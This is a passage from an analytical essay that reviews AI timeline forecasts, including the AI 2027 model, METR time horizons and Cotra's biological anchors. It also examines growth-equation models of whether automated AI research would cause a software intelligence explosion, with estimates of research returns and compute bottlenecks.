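The model's time horizons also matched METR's earlier measurements poorly when projected backwards. The AI Futures Project says the correction makes the accelerating curve fit the past much better and the constant one fit worse. The group admits that the good fit was luck, since nobody had compared the model with past data before publishing it. It also agrees with titotal that many different curves pass through the same points. Titotal gave two curves, each with three parameters, that were almost indistinguishable on METR's data, yet by 2030 one predicted an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon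 of only a few months.

The fitted curve for RE-Bench had a different weakness, which was that it assumed AI could pass the target. Lifland and Jurkovic fitted a sigmoid with a ceiling of about 2.0, well above their target of 1.5 for the best human. They reported that moving the ceiling by 0.25 changed the date by only about half a year, but every ceiling they tried was above the target. With a ceiling of 1.4, AI would never have reached it. The early scores were not enough to determine the ceiling, as was also true of the sigmoids that other researchers fitted to METR's curve. The simulation used each forecaster's own range of saturation dates instead of the fitted curve, which predicted 2026. Lifland's range ran from September 2025 to January 2031.

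The graph that most readers saw, on the scenario's website and in its authors' social media posts, showed a smooth curve rising through METR's data that no run of the model had produced. According to the caption, each doubling got 15% easier, but the model used 10%. Lifland compared the curve with simulations that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027 and agreed that it was unrepresentative. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found that the 80% time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the model but only 0.66 times the pace of the published graph, so checking the forecast against the graph would have made AI progress look a third too slow when it was on schedule by the model.

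However, being on schedule was weak evidence that the doublings were getting faster. Eleven months after the start, the curve with faster doublings is only about 16% above the one with constant doublings. After twenty months, it is twice as high.

Together, corrections and improvements moved the first method's median, with Lifland's numbers, from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. The largest change in the May revision, a better treatment of diminishing returns to research, added 13 months. The group paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each.

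They still disagree about whether the model was worth using. Titotal thinks that a model without strong theoretical support or a good test against data should not guide anyone's life decisions, and recommends plans that can survive extreme uncertainty. The group replies that "vibes+modeling is better than just vibes alone", and that some decisions require a guess about dates. A person choosing whether to start law school has to consider whether AI will soon do lawyers' work, and ignoring the question amounts to assuming that it won't. This is a good argument for making an estimate, but a weaker one for trusting a complicated estimate over a simple one, since a reader can easily see what a simple extrapolation assumes.

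### The AI Futures Model and its sensitive parameter

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* replaced the old model in December 2025. It forecasts an "automated coder", AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using it for coding. It simulates growth in effective compute, the computing power used to train AI, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Its first version used METR's time horizon to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder would need.

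One setting in the model controls how much easier or harder each doubling of the time horizon gets. When a commentator on titotal's critique set it to 1, so that every doubling takes the same increase in effective compute, the forecast date for automated coding moved to 2042. Kokotajlo's median around the time of this test was late 2029. The commentator left the rest of the model unchanged, including the help AI gives to research. The date moved so far partly because the forecasters expect computing power and the number of researchers to grow more slowly after the next few years, so any remaining doublings would take longer.

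The commentator thought recent data were consistent with a setting of 1, but the forecasters had theoretical reasons to expect easier doublings. Someone who gives each side an even chance should not settle on a midway date in the mid-2030s, because the evidence supports an early or a late date much better.

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder had moved to mid-2028 by April 2026. One reason was a new judgement that the coder would need a time horizon of one year instead of three, though no measurement shows which requirement is right. The change removes about 1.6 doublings of the horizon, or more than six months if each doubling takes four months.

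In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that this approach had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knew what time horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and different views on acceleration led to vastly different dates. They added two other ways to set the requirement. One uses the leading AI company's revenue, and the other, which they prefer, uses uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up the work of a company's programmers.

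The simplest version of the uplift method has three inputs. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the excess over 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. On these estimates, the excess must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. The update also mentions other values, which give quite different dates when counted from mid-August 2026.

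| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time of the excess | Uplift reaches 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (Anthropic staff survey) | 2 months (same surveys, uncorrected) | January 2027 |
| 2 | 3.5 months (surveys, corrected) | November 2027 |
| 2 | 5 months (Kokotajlo) | May 2028 |
| 1.04 (Kokotajlo's rough lower bound) | 5 months | spring 2030 |

Unlike the old model, this one doesn't become infinite, and its target is easier to interpret. But its main inputs are employees' reports of their own productivity, and Kokotajlo suspected that the staff of an AI company overestimate how productive they are.

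Kokotajlo was struck that estimates based on time horizon, uplift and revenue all gave nearly the same date, and he became slightly more confident. But he had picked the inputs for all three. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that the forecasters may have unconsciously favored values that confirmed their existing views, although they tried not to look at the results while choosing. Agreement between the methods would be stronger evidence if different people had chosen the inputs without knowing one another's dates.

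### The forecast of November 2026

The forecast changed again after METR estimated that AI had greatly accelerated progress at Anthropic. The table shows how the dates changed from model to model. The milestones differ, and an AI that replaces researchers is harder to build than one that replaces programmers.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder (first method, Lifland's inputs) | August 2027 |
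| May 2025 | The same, revised | February 2029 |
| After all corrections | The same | November 2029 |
| Around the end of 2025 | Automated coder (Kokotajlo) | late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder (Kokotajlo) | mid-2028 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher (whole group) | probably 2027 |

In November, Lifland and colleagues also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work better than top experts would exist before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

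One of their methods used the existing model but kept only the simulated futures in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026. In those futures, the median date for the superhuman researcher was February 2027. This is a reasonable way to bring new evidence into a model, but the remaining runs are the few with unusual settings (under 4% even of Kokotajlo's runs), and they are a good guide only if those settings are the real reason for the speed-up. METR's range was also wide. It would not have been surprised by a total acceleration factor as low as 1.3, and if AI accounted for the same share of that, AI's contribution would be only about 1.2.

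Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, proposes a cause that the filter would miss. Anthropic may have given its researchers much more computing power for experiments, which would make sense if AI had made them more productive. By his calculation, doubling the growth of that computing power would speed up overall progress by a factor of 1.24 without any more help from AI. He also objects that METR's evidence concerns only AI research. In the model, the step from a superhuman researcher to AI that beats experts in every field is one more research problem. People who forecast later dates expect that step to require data from outside AI companies, which takes time to collect, and evidence of faster coding at Anthropic cannot settle that disagreement.

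Zvi Mowshowitz accepts the direction of the change but puts the probability of a superhuman researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He thinks many of those who moved their dates were correcting for having ignored earlier reports from the companies, and that some have now overcorrected.

### Progress against the scenario

Because AI 2027 gives dates and numbers, its predictions can be checked against events without relying on the model's equations. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They had averaged the results within each category first, and averaging the individual predictions instead gave 75% on the same data. By August their estimate had risen to between 70% and 90%, depending on which measures they counted and how they averaged them.

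AI 2027 overestimated some figures and underestimated others. It predicted that AI would score 85% on a standard programming benchmark by mid-2025, but the best real score was 74.5%. It forecast annual revenue of $18 billion for OpenAI, which reached about $20 billion. Its account of early 2026, when AI automates much of the coding at the leading company, held up well, unlike its account of mid-2026, when China merges its AI projects into one.

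The measure closest to an intelligence explosion has changed the most. In August the forecasters found that AI's uplift to software research was well behind the scenario, partly because they had lowered their estimate of what the uplift had been in early 2025. In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's report that the AI-driven acceleration of progress was five months ahead of the scenario. These quantities differ, but both are meant to measure how much AI helps to improve AI. Three months of real progress can hardly explain the whole change, so most of it must come from new information about what was already happening.

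Ramez Naam's comparison with work inside companies points the other way. He finds that, at 80% success, the task lengths in the original scenario were 111 times what comparable models achieved on real work at OpenAI and 114 times what they achieved at Google. Both ratios are larger than those he calculates from METR's curve. The misdrawn graph rose faster than the model did, which may explain some of the difference.

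Most other forecasters did worse than *AI 2027*, and they underestimated progress rather than overestimating it. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public had expected much less than happened, and AI experts somewhat less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised in six months tended to arrive in six to eighteen months. *AI 2027* was similarly optimistic. On this record, its authors' views on the next year or two deserve more weight than those of people who dismissed the scenario as science fiction.

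### Biological anchors

Cotra's report used the brain, rather than a trend in AI's abilities, to estimate how much computing power developers would need to train a "transformative" AI, one with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution. It then estimated when somebody could afford that much computing power.

Cotra's central estimate is that a brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁵ calculations per second. A person reaches about 32 years of age in 10⁹ seconds, so learning to be an adult takes 10²⁴ calculations. Her upper anchor was the total computation in the nervous systems of all our ancestors since neurons evolved, about 10⁴¹. She gave most of the weight to anchors in between, which are based on how much data a neural network about as powerful as a brain would need. That amount depends on how long the network must act before it gets feedback on whether it did well. AI Futures Project's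 *Beyond the Last Horizon* credits this part of Cotra's report with the first discussion of task horizons, an idea METR later turned into a measurement.

The lowest and highest anchors differ by a factor of 10¹⁷. Cotra chose the anchors' weights by judgement, giving 5% to the human lifetime, 10% to evolution and 65% to the three neural network anchors. Moving most of the weight to one end would shift her date by decades, even with the same equations and chip data.

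Cotra's median forecast was around 2050. In 2022 she moved it to 2040, and her forecasts in 2026 were much earlier still. Scott Alexander later reviewed the report and found that much of it had held up, including the assumption that training ever larger neural networks would work. The worst error was the rate of algorithmic progress. Cotra had assumed that better algorithms would halve the computing power needed for a given result every two to three years, but later estimates put the halving time at about eight months. Companies also enlarged their training runs somewhat faster than she had expected.

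The first error can change the forecast by about six years. Suppose effective compute has to grow ten-billion-fold, and companies triple the computing power of their largest training runs every year. If algorithms improve by 30% a year, effective compute grows 3.9-fold a year and the wait is 17 years. If they improve 2.8-fold a year, the wait is 11 years.

The biological anchors forecast, which critics might have called detailed guesswork in 2020, erred mainly in an ordinary number that researchers could later measure. Almost everyone who now makes such forecasts would consider its date too late.

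### What readers could correct, and what they could not

These corrections were possible because the models were published. Titotal could run the code backwards because it was public, and Alexander could replace one of Cotra's inputs because she had given it a value. Similarly, the AI Futures Project mentions that correcting some parameters in a takeoff model by the researcher Tom Davidson moves its median for transformative AI from about 2040 to about 2030. Nobody could have corrected Yudkowsky's 2008 forecast this way, since he never said how large the missing quantities were.

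The main judgements are harder to correct. There is no dataset of AI systems that took over AI research, so nobody can look up the time horizon this requires or the rate at which doublings get easier near that point. Publishing these numbers helps readers find where they disagree, but doesn't settle who is right. Running thousands of simulations doesn't settle it either, because the spread of results, like von Foerster's margin of error, leaves out any mistake that all the runs share.

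The forecasters know this, and they adjust the output by hand. In April 2025 Lifland moved the second method's median from December 2028 to 2030 to allow for unknown mistakes. In August 2026 he was glad he had, and three months later he expected an even harder milestone in 2027. His colleague Brendan Halstead found the August model overconfident and lowered its 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60%. Under the rule Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg proposed for unsound models, someone would arrive at 60% if they thought the model had a 75% chance of being sound and would have estimated 30% without it. Halstead gave no such breakdown, so readers cannot examine how he reached his figure.

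## A growth model of automated AI research and the estimates behind it

*AI 2027* and its successors mainly forecast when AI will take over AI research. Other models start from that moment and predict whether progress would keep accelerating without more chips or people. They adapt an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how research raises productivity. Chan and colleagues use the simplest version. Whether it predicts an explosion depends on whether the returns to research effort, r, are above or below 1, and published estimates fall on both sides.

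### The equation, step by step

Let A be the quality of AI software, meaning the algorithms, data, code and everything else in AI development apart from the chips. Let E be the amount of research labour. Software then improves at the rate

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

The constant λ describes how much extra labour helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is lower, some of them duplicate one another's work. The constant β describes how quickly improvements become harder to find, which is easier to see after dividing both sides by A:

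growth rate of A = E^λ ÷ A^β

As software gets better, the denominator rises, so a fixed number of researchers achieves slower and slower growth. AI companies have avoided this slowdown so far by hiring more researchers.

Now suppose that AI does all the research and the number of chips stays the same. Whenever software becomes twice as efficient to run, the company can run twice as many AI researchers. E is then always k × A, for some constant k, and

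growth rate of A = k^λ × A^(λ−β)

If λ is greater than β, growth speeds up as software improves. If the two are equal, growth is exponential, and if λ is smaller, growth slows even though the workforce keeps expanding. Since r is defined as λ ÷ β, growth speeds up only if r is above 1.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate the threshold with an example in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Suppose one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double the software's efficiency. After two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the second doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the third then takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two researchers finish it in a month and a half. If the number of papers needed keeps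 rising by half with each doubling, the infinite series of doublings takes eight months in total.

Improvements get harder to find in both scenarios, but the scenarios differ in whether each doubling takes more than twice as much work as the last. For computer chips, each doubling took far less than twice as much. The 18-fold rise in chip research that Thorstad cites implies an r of about 5, and Eth and Davidson also give about 5 for graphics chips.

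### Ten times faster in 17 months

For their example, Chan and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. These are averages of estimates that Ho and Whitfill (2025) made for three fields of AI in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, published by the research group Epoch AI. Because λ exceeds β by 0.39, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76% as long as the last. The growth rate increases tenfold after about 8.5 doublings.

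Chan and colleagues start from a doubling time of 4.5 months, an estimate of how fast software improvements alone now raise the efficiency of training. Rounding up to nine doublings gives

4.5 × (1 + 0.76 + 0.76² + … + 0.76⁸) ≈ 17 months

A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

Continuing the series to infinity adds only two months, so a sceptic who rejects infinite growth still has to explain why the growth in the first 17 months would not happen.

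The 17-month figure is less well supported than the claim that progress would accelerate, because the threshold for acceleration depends on the ratio of λ to β, while the speed depends on their difference. Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that their data cannot provide good separate estimates of the two exponents, but hope that the ratio is more reliable. They also call a λ above 1 unrealistic, because it means doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace. The table keeps r at Chan and colleagues' value of 1.39 and varies only λ.

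| λ | β | Time until progress is ten times faster | Improvement in software by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 17 months | about 370-fold |
| 0.60 | 0.43 | 3 years | about a millionfold |
| 0.30 | 0.22 | 6 years | about a trillionfold |

The value 0.60 comes from Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They halve it to 0.30 to allow for a fixed supply of computing power for experiments. They also guess that software could improve by a factor of between 10⁶ and 10¹⁶ after full automation before reaching its limits. In the lower rows, software might therefore reach those limits before progress became ten times faster.

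However, the example starts at today's pace, as though AI researchers merely replaced the existing staff. Chan and colleagues estimate elsewhere that the number of researchers would jump, which would make progress faster. OpenAI can generate about 10¹³ tokens, or fragments of text, a day. An AI system uses roughly 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a person a working day, so OpenAI's chips could do the work of some 20 million researchers. The estimate could be ten times too high or too low, but the leading companies employ only thousands of researchers.

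With λ at 1.40, a thousandfold increase in labour would immediately make progress 16,000 times faster, which is implausible. Davidson and Houlden instead assume an immediate speed-up of between 2 and 32 times, with a median of 8. Their evidence includes a survey of five researchers, whose guesses for the speed-up in AI progress as a whole ranged from 2 to 20 times.

After a large initial jump, progress can be very fast for a while even if r is below 1. Eth and Davidson work through a case in which r is 0.7 and the first doubling after automation takes a month. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Although each doubling takes longer than the last, software improves about 30-fold in ten months. At a constant doubling time of 4.5 months, the same improvement would take nearly two years.

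### Estimating r before automation

Researchers can estimate r without waiting for full automation. If software grows at a steady rate, E^λ ÷ A^β must stay constant, so λ times the growth rate of labour equals β times the growth rate of software. Rearranging gives

r = growth rate of A ÷ growth rate of E

This means that r is the number of times software has doubled for each doubling of research labour.

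Ho and Whitfill applied this idea to computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. To measure labour, they counted the papers in each field in OpenAlex, a public index of research, though Chan and colleagues describe the measure as the number of different authors. To measure software, they used existing estimates of how quickly the computing power needed for a given result had fallen. These estimates gave only one average rate per field rather than yearly figures, so Ho and Whitfill had to assume steady progress. They then used Bayesian inference, with starting assumptions loose enough not to favour a particular answer.

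Their central estimates of r run from 1.2 to 1.9, with 1.26 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models. The next table gives the 90% intervals and what each end would mean for the time between doublings after full automation, if λ is 1.

| Field | 90% interval for r | Each doubling, at the low end | Each doubling, at the high end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 0.727–2.094 | 30% longer than the last | 30% shorter |
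| Reinforcement learning | 0.380–2.708 | three times as long | 35% shorter |
| Language models | 1.069–3.212 | 4% shorter | 38% shorter |

Two of the three intervals for r include values below 1, where progress would fade. If errors are roughly symmetric on a logarithmic scale, the computer vision data give about a 75% chance that r is above 1. The interval for reinforcement learning is too wide to be much evidence either way.

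For language models, the most relevant field, even the low end is just above 1. But Ho and Whitfill got a lower figure with a second method, which used data on OpenAI from 2022 to 2025 instead of paper counts. OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and its spending on computing power about 3.7-fold. They gave computing power two thirds of the weight, roughly its share of the research budget, so total research input grew about 3.2-fold a year. Over the same period, algorithms became about three times as efficient each year. Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of research input (1.1 by 1.15 on a logarithmic scale) gives 0.96.

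These figures also apply to a case where computing power keeps growing. Ho and Whitfill calculate that holding it fixed could cut each estimate to a third of its value, which would put them all below 1.

### Adjustments that change the answer

Eth and Davidson collected earlier estimates of r for several kinds of software. The estimates range from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles, with image recognition at 1.4. Allowing for improvements that such estimates miss, they put r for AI software at 1 to 4, then lowered the range to 0.5 to 2 because the number of chips would be fixed. They concluded that one "can't be confident either way" about an explosion.

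A little over four months later, Davidson and Houlden showed how they got from the data to a single figure. They began with the 1.4 for image recognition and made five changes:

| Reason for the change | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Better training makes AI more capable as well as cheaper | 2.8 |
| The data leave out improvements made after the main training | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments would stop growing | 3 |
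| Researchers could no longer exploit ever larger computers | 1.7 |
| Returns will worsen by 2030 as software nears its limits | 1.2 |

Their range around 1.2 runs from 0.4 to 3.6, and they give about a 60% chance that progress would at first accelerate.

The adjustments are easy to dispute because they are set out explicitly, and each is large compared with the gap between 1.2 and the threshold of 1. Without the doubling in the top row, the final value of r would be 0.6, so changing that one debatable judgement can move r below the threshold even if the data stay the same. The final value would be about 2.1 without the reduction for larger computers. Davidson and Houlden based the doubling on small machine-learning experiments and studies of human productivity, neither of which measured how well AI does research.

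### Weaknesses in the measurements

Counting papers or authors is a crude way to measure research labour because ideas move between fields. For example, language models rely on residual connections, which owe much to computer vision research that a count of language papers leaves out. Including every neighbouring field would add many researchers who contributed nothing. The estimate of r depends on the count's growth rate, not its size. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than AI companies have, so Ho and Whitfill suspect that a broader count would raise r.

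Another problem, by contrast, lowers the estimate of r. Computing power was growing rapidly in the years that supply the data, so some apparent progress in ideas may have come from larger machines. Some ideas also work only at large scale. Chan and colleagues give the example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which produces much larger gains with a lot of training computation than with a little. Davidson and Houlden tried to estimate the size of this effect for image recognition. Efficiency doubled every 9 months by one method, but every 16 months by another that held the level of performance fixed, and they used that difference to reduce their estimate from 3 to 1.7.

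The estimates also measure the wrong kind of efficiency. The number of AI researchers follows exactly from A if A measures how efficiently AI runs. But the data measure how efficiently companies can train AI, and better training mostly produces more capable systems rather than more of them. Chan and colleagues assume that doubling training efficiency has the same effect as doubling the number of researchers, an assumption they call "potentially questionable".

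If effective labour grows as A^c instead of A, the growth rate depends on A^(λc−β), and progress accelerates only if r is greater than 1/c. This means r must exceed 0.5 if c is 2, but must exceed 2 if c is 0.5. A high c is plausible if no number of mediocre researchers can replace a brilliant one, but there is hardly any evidence about the value of c for AI.

Finally, the equation doesn't limit how much research can happen at once. Given enough researchers, it allows any amount of progress in five minutes, even though experiments take time and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. Economists have tested the equation on research workforces that grew by a few percent a year, not a thousandfold in a few months. The economist Phil Trammell has proposed a version that limits parallel work, but Ho and Whitfill note that this version is harder to fit to data.

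### Efficiency and capability as separate conditions

In Jones's equation, enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds this implausible for AI research because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students could do better work than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's model divides research into many tasks, some that AI can do and some that still need people. AI can then improve in capability, by learning to do more of the tasks, or in efficiency, by getting more done per chip on the tasks it can already do.

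An explosion requires both. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks almost for nothing and then waits for people to do the rest. If only capability improves, the company has to spread the same amount of AI labour over more and more tasks. The model therefore has two versions of r, and the lower one determines what happens:

efficiency returns = growth rate of efficiency ÷ growth rate of research labour

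capability returns = rate at which the human-only share shrinks ÷ ((1 − σ) × growth rate of research labour)

Here σ measures how well extra work on one task makes up for a lack of work on another. Tadepalli takes its value, 0.61, from an existing economic model because nobody has measured σ for AI research.

To estimate how fast the human-only share shrinks, he combines METR's time horizons with METR's measurements of how long people took to do 96 tasks. He estimates that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. He attributes a little under half of the horizon's growth to software and the rest to more computing power. He then ran 200,000 simulations, drawing each input from a range of plausible values.

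| | Best estimate | 95% interval | Simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Both at once | | | 49% |

Tadepalli warns that 49% is the share of simulations with an explosion, not the probability of one. His more reliable finding is that efficiency is the more likely obstacle, since it was the lower of the two in 80% of simulations.

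The high capability returns partly depend on tasks that nobody has timed. Only 15 of the 96 tasks took people more than four hours, and the longest took 18.5 hours. METR has since reported a time horizon of 27 hours, so the formula now covers tasks longer than any in the sample.

Efficiency returns depend even more on the choice of data. Tadepalli averages four estimates of how fast efficiency grows. One of them removes gains that depend on the scale of training, which reduces a nearly 7,000-fold improvement between 2012 and 2023 to a factor of 2.6. Omitting that estimate would raise efficiency returns from 1.07 to about 1.26. Research labour is just as uncertain. Tadepalli uses staff growth at the leading companies, about 2.4-fold a year, but research and engineering staff across the whole sector grew by only about 23% a year. With the sector's figure, efficiency returns would be about 4.4.

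"Explosion" here means any acceleration that sustains itself, however slow. With r at 1.07, λ at 1 (the highest value Tadepalli's model allows) and a first doubling of 4.5 months, progress would take more than seven years to become ten times faster. An r slightly above the threshold is therefore not enough to fit years of progress into months.

Tadepalli's result does not replace Chan and colleagues' calculation, because some tasks in his model always need people. His model also leaves out the computing power that experiments use and the possibility that AI might choose research directions better than any person. But his result shows that a single value of r can obscure a bottleneck. Looking only at capability would have put the share of simulations with an explosion at 85% instead of 49%.

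### The feedback loop today

The condition r > 1 applies once AI does all the research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) work out a condition for the present, when AI does only part of the research. The strength of the loop is the product of three effects: that of better AI on research effort, that of research effort on algorithms, and that of better algorithms on AI. If the product is above 1, the loop can sustain an acceleration by itself.

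They measure AI's ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. They calculate that the product reaches 1 if each extra point on the index makes AI research 15% more productive. Engineers' reports of how much AI helps them suggest that the real figure has been about 9% since coding agents arrived.

The product is therefore about 0.6, which falls short of the threshold by much less than Naam's factor of five to ten. Each gain leads to a further gain 0.6 times as large, so the total approaches 1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + …, or 2.5 times the progress that hiring people and buying chips would produce without the loop. At 0.9 the multiple would be 10. Progress could become ten times faster without crossing the threshold, but only after the gains had time to accumulate, and only while companies kept adding people and chips.

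Cunningham and colleagues describe their calculation as rough, and it relies on engineers' estimates of their own productivity, which are weak evidence. They also find that the return per point has been rising, so they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon. Anyone who cites the 9% as evidence against an explosion should expect to change their mind if it reaches 15%.

### Measurements that would narrow r

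Tadepalli calculates that knowing only the growth rate of efficiency would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether his model produces an explosion, far more than knowing any other single input would. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth had an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

The estimates Cunningham and colleagues collected show how much room there is for improvement. The table converts each into a value of r, assuming, as Tadepalli does, that research labour grows 2.4-fold a year.

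| Yearly gain in efficiency | What the estimate covers | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Main training phase, small models | 0.5 |
| 2.5-fold | Main training phase, largest models | 1.1 |
| 3-fold | Main training phase | 1.3 |
| 3.5-fold | All software | 1.5 |
| 10-fold | All software | 2.7 |

Companies could narrow this range by publishing how much computing power they have used to train their models since 2024. Cunningham and colleagues also ask them to publish how they divide their research budgets among staff, experiments and running AI researchers, and what share of technical advances AI produces. They found no public data on how much computing power companies use to run AI for research.

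Better records would still not separate the effects of new ideas from those of the computing power that grew alongside them, so Ho and Whitfill propose experiments. One would give research teams randomly chosen computing budgets and measure how much each team improved its algorithms. If teams with small budgets did nearly as well as those with large ones, a shortage of chips would be less likely to stop the loop. A second would test whether improvements found in small training runs still work in large ones. A third would vary algorithms and training data separately to find out how much past progress came from better data.

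A similar experiment could measure λ directly. A company could set different numbers of AI agents to work on the same problem, with the same computing budget for experiments, and compare how quickly each group progressed. This would be much cheaper than randomising human researchers, and it would test the equation with far larger workforces than any in the historical data, at least for problems small enough to repeat.

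The most important experiments may be the least practical, because testing whether an idea works at the largest scale requires a training run of that size, which only a few companies can afford. A commenter on Ho and Whitfill's article doubted that this was the right approach, and would rather study the obstacles, such as AI's need for so much data, that prevent it from doing particular research tasks. Such studies could show when full automation is likely, but not how quickly ideas run out afterwards.

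### The credence these estimates support

Davidson and Houlden give about 60% to acceleration after full automation, and 49% of Tadepalli's simulations have an explosion. Both results draw on Epoch AI's estimates of algorithmic progress, so they are not fully independent support for even odds. Still, they show that careful people who work through the numbers end up near the middle. To get 90% or 10% from these models, someone would have to choose values for the disputed inputs that favor one outcome, and nobody has the measurements to justify that.

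Davidson and Houlden combine the initial jump, r and the ceiling on software in a simulation with no new chips. They find about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten would. They consider thirty years of progress in one year to be out of reach without a radically new approach to AI.

These probabilities all assume that full automation has already happened. Someone who gives a 70% chance to full automation by 2030, and a 50% chance to self-sustaining acceleration after that, should give a 35% chance to automation by 2030 followed by such acceleration. If they instead use Davidson and Houlden's 20% for an explosion that fits ten years of progress into one, the combined chance is 14%.

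Doubts about the equation itself would change these figures again. If the equation has a 60% chance of being a usable guide, and the fallback probability is 20% if it isn't, the rule for unsound models turns the even odds into 38%. Eth and Davidson point out that r must eventually fall as software approaches its limits, so acceleration is more likely if full automation comes soon. Someone who moves their date for automation from 2040 to 2028 therefore has some reason to raise their credence that acceleration would follow.

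## Models in which the feedback loop is too weak, short of computing power or delayed

Chan and colleagues' 17-month calculation assumes that adding AI researchers always speeds up progress, even without more chips for experiments, and that every improvement speeds up research immediately. Some models drop one of these assumptions. Others address whether today's feedback loop is strong enough to sustain itself. Several predict no explosion, but they set very different limits on progress, and some still allow many years' worth of progress in one year.

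### More researchers without more experiments

Researchers need computing power to test their ideas. If better software lets a company run a thousand times as many AI researchers on the same chips, they still have to share the old supply of experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, ask how far extra labour can make up for this. They combine labour, L, and computing power for research, K, into a total research effort, F:

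F = [γK^s + (1 − γ)L^s]^(1/s), where s = 1 − 1/σ

Here γ is the weight of computing power, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how well labour and computing power can replace each other. The table shows the factor by which research effort rises if only labour grows and both inputs have equal weight.

| Increase in AI researchers | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.9 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
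| 10-fold | 1.8 | 2.9 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 1,000-fold | 2.0 | 17 | 32 | 266 |
| Millionfold | 2.0 | 88 | 1,000 | about 250,000 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 512 | no limit | no limit |

When σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, however many researchers a company adds. The condition for an explosion therefore depends on σ. With λ and β as in Jones's equation, and r equal to λ ÷ β, it is:

| Elasticity | Condition | Meaning |
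|---|---|---|
| σ above 1 | λ > β | r must exceed 1 |
| σ equal to 1 | (1 − γ)λ > β | r must exceed 1 ÷ (1 − γ) |
| σ below 1 | β < 0 | ideas must get easier to find |

If computing power has two thirds of the weight, the middle condition requires an r above 3. This matches Ho and Whitfill's warning that a fixed supply of chips could cut their estimates of r to a third of their value. Whitfill and Wu find the bottom condition fairly implausible, because under it a constant number of human researchers could produce an explosion by themselves.

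"Explosion" in these conditions means growth that accelerates without limit. An elasticity of 0.9 rules that out, but a millionfold increase in labour would still raise research effort 88-fold. If λ is 0.6, that would make progress about 15 times faster at first, before ideas became harder to find. At an elasticity of 0.5, progress could never become more than about 1.5 times faster. A sceptic who argues from a shortage of computing power therefore has to say how far below 1 the elasticity is.

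### Two answers from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu estimate σ from what companies bought as prices changed:

ln(K/L) = σ × ln(wage ÷ price of computing power) + constant

The data are 27 observations, one per company and year, for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used far more of it per researcher. This gives an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 2.58, so when the relative price of computing power halves, a company uses about six times as much per researcher. On this estimate, labour and computing power are good substitutes.

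Their second method counts experiments instead of calculations. Tests on a small model may not show what will happen in a large one, so researchers may need experiments close to the size of the largest current models, which keep growing. This method gives a σ of −0.10. The model doesn't allow values below zero, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

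A simple case shows how the same behaviour can give both answers, depending on whether we count calculations or experiments. Suppose the price of computing power halves and a company with a fixed staff buys six times as much for research. It is then buying six times as many calculations at half the price each. But if its largest training run also becomes six times as big, it can run only as many full-size experiments as before, at three times the price each. It still buys the same number of experiments, as it would if it had no substitute for them.

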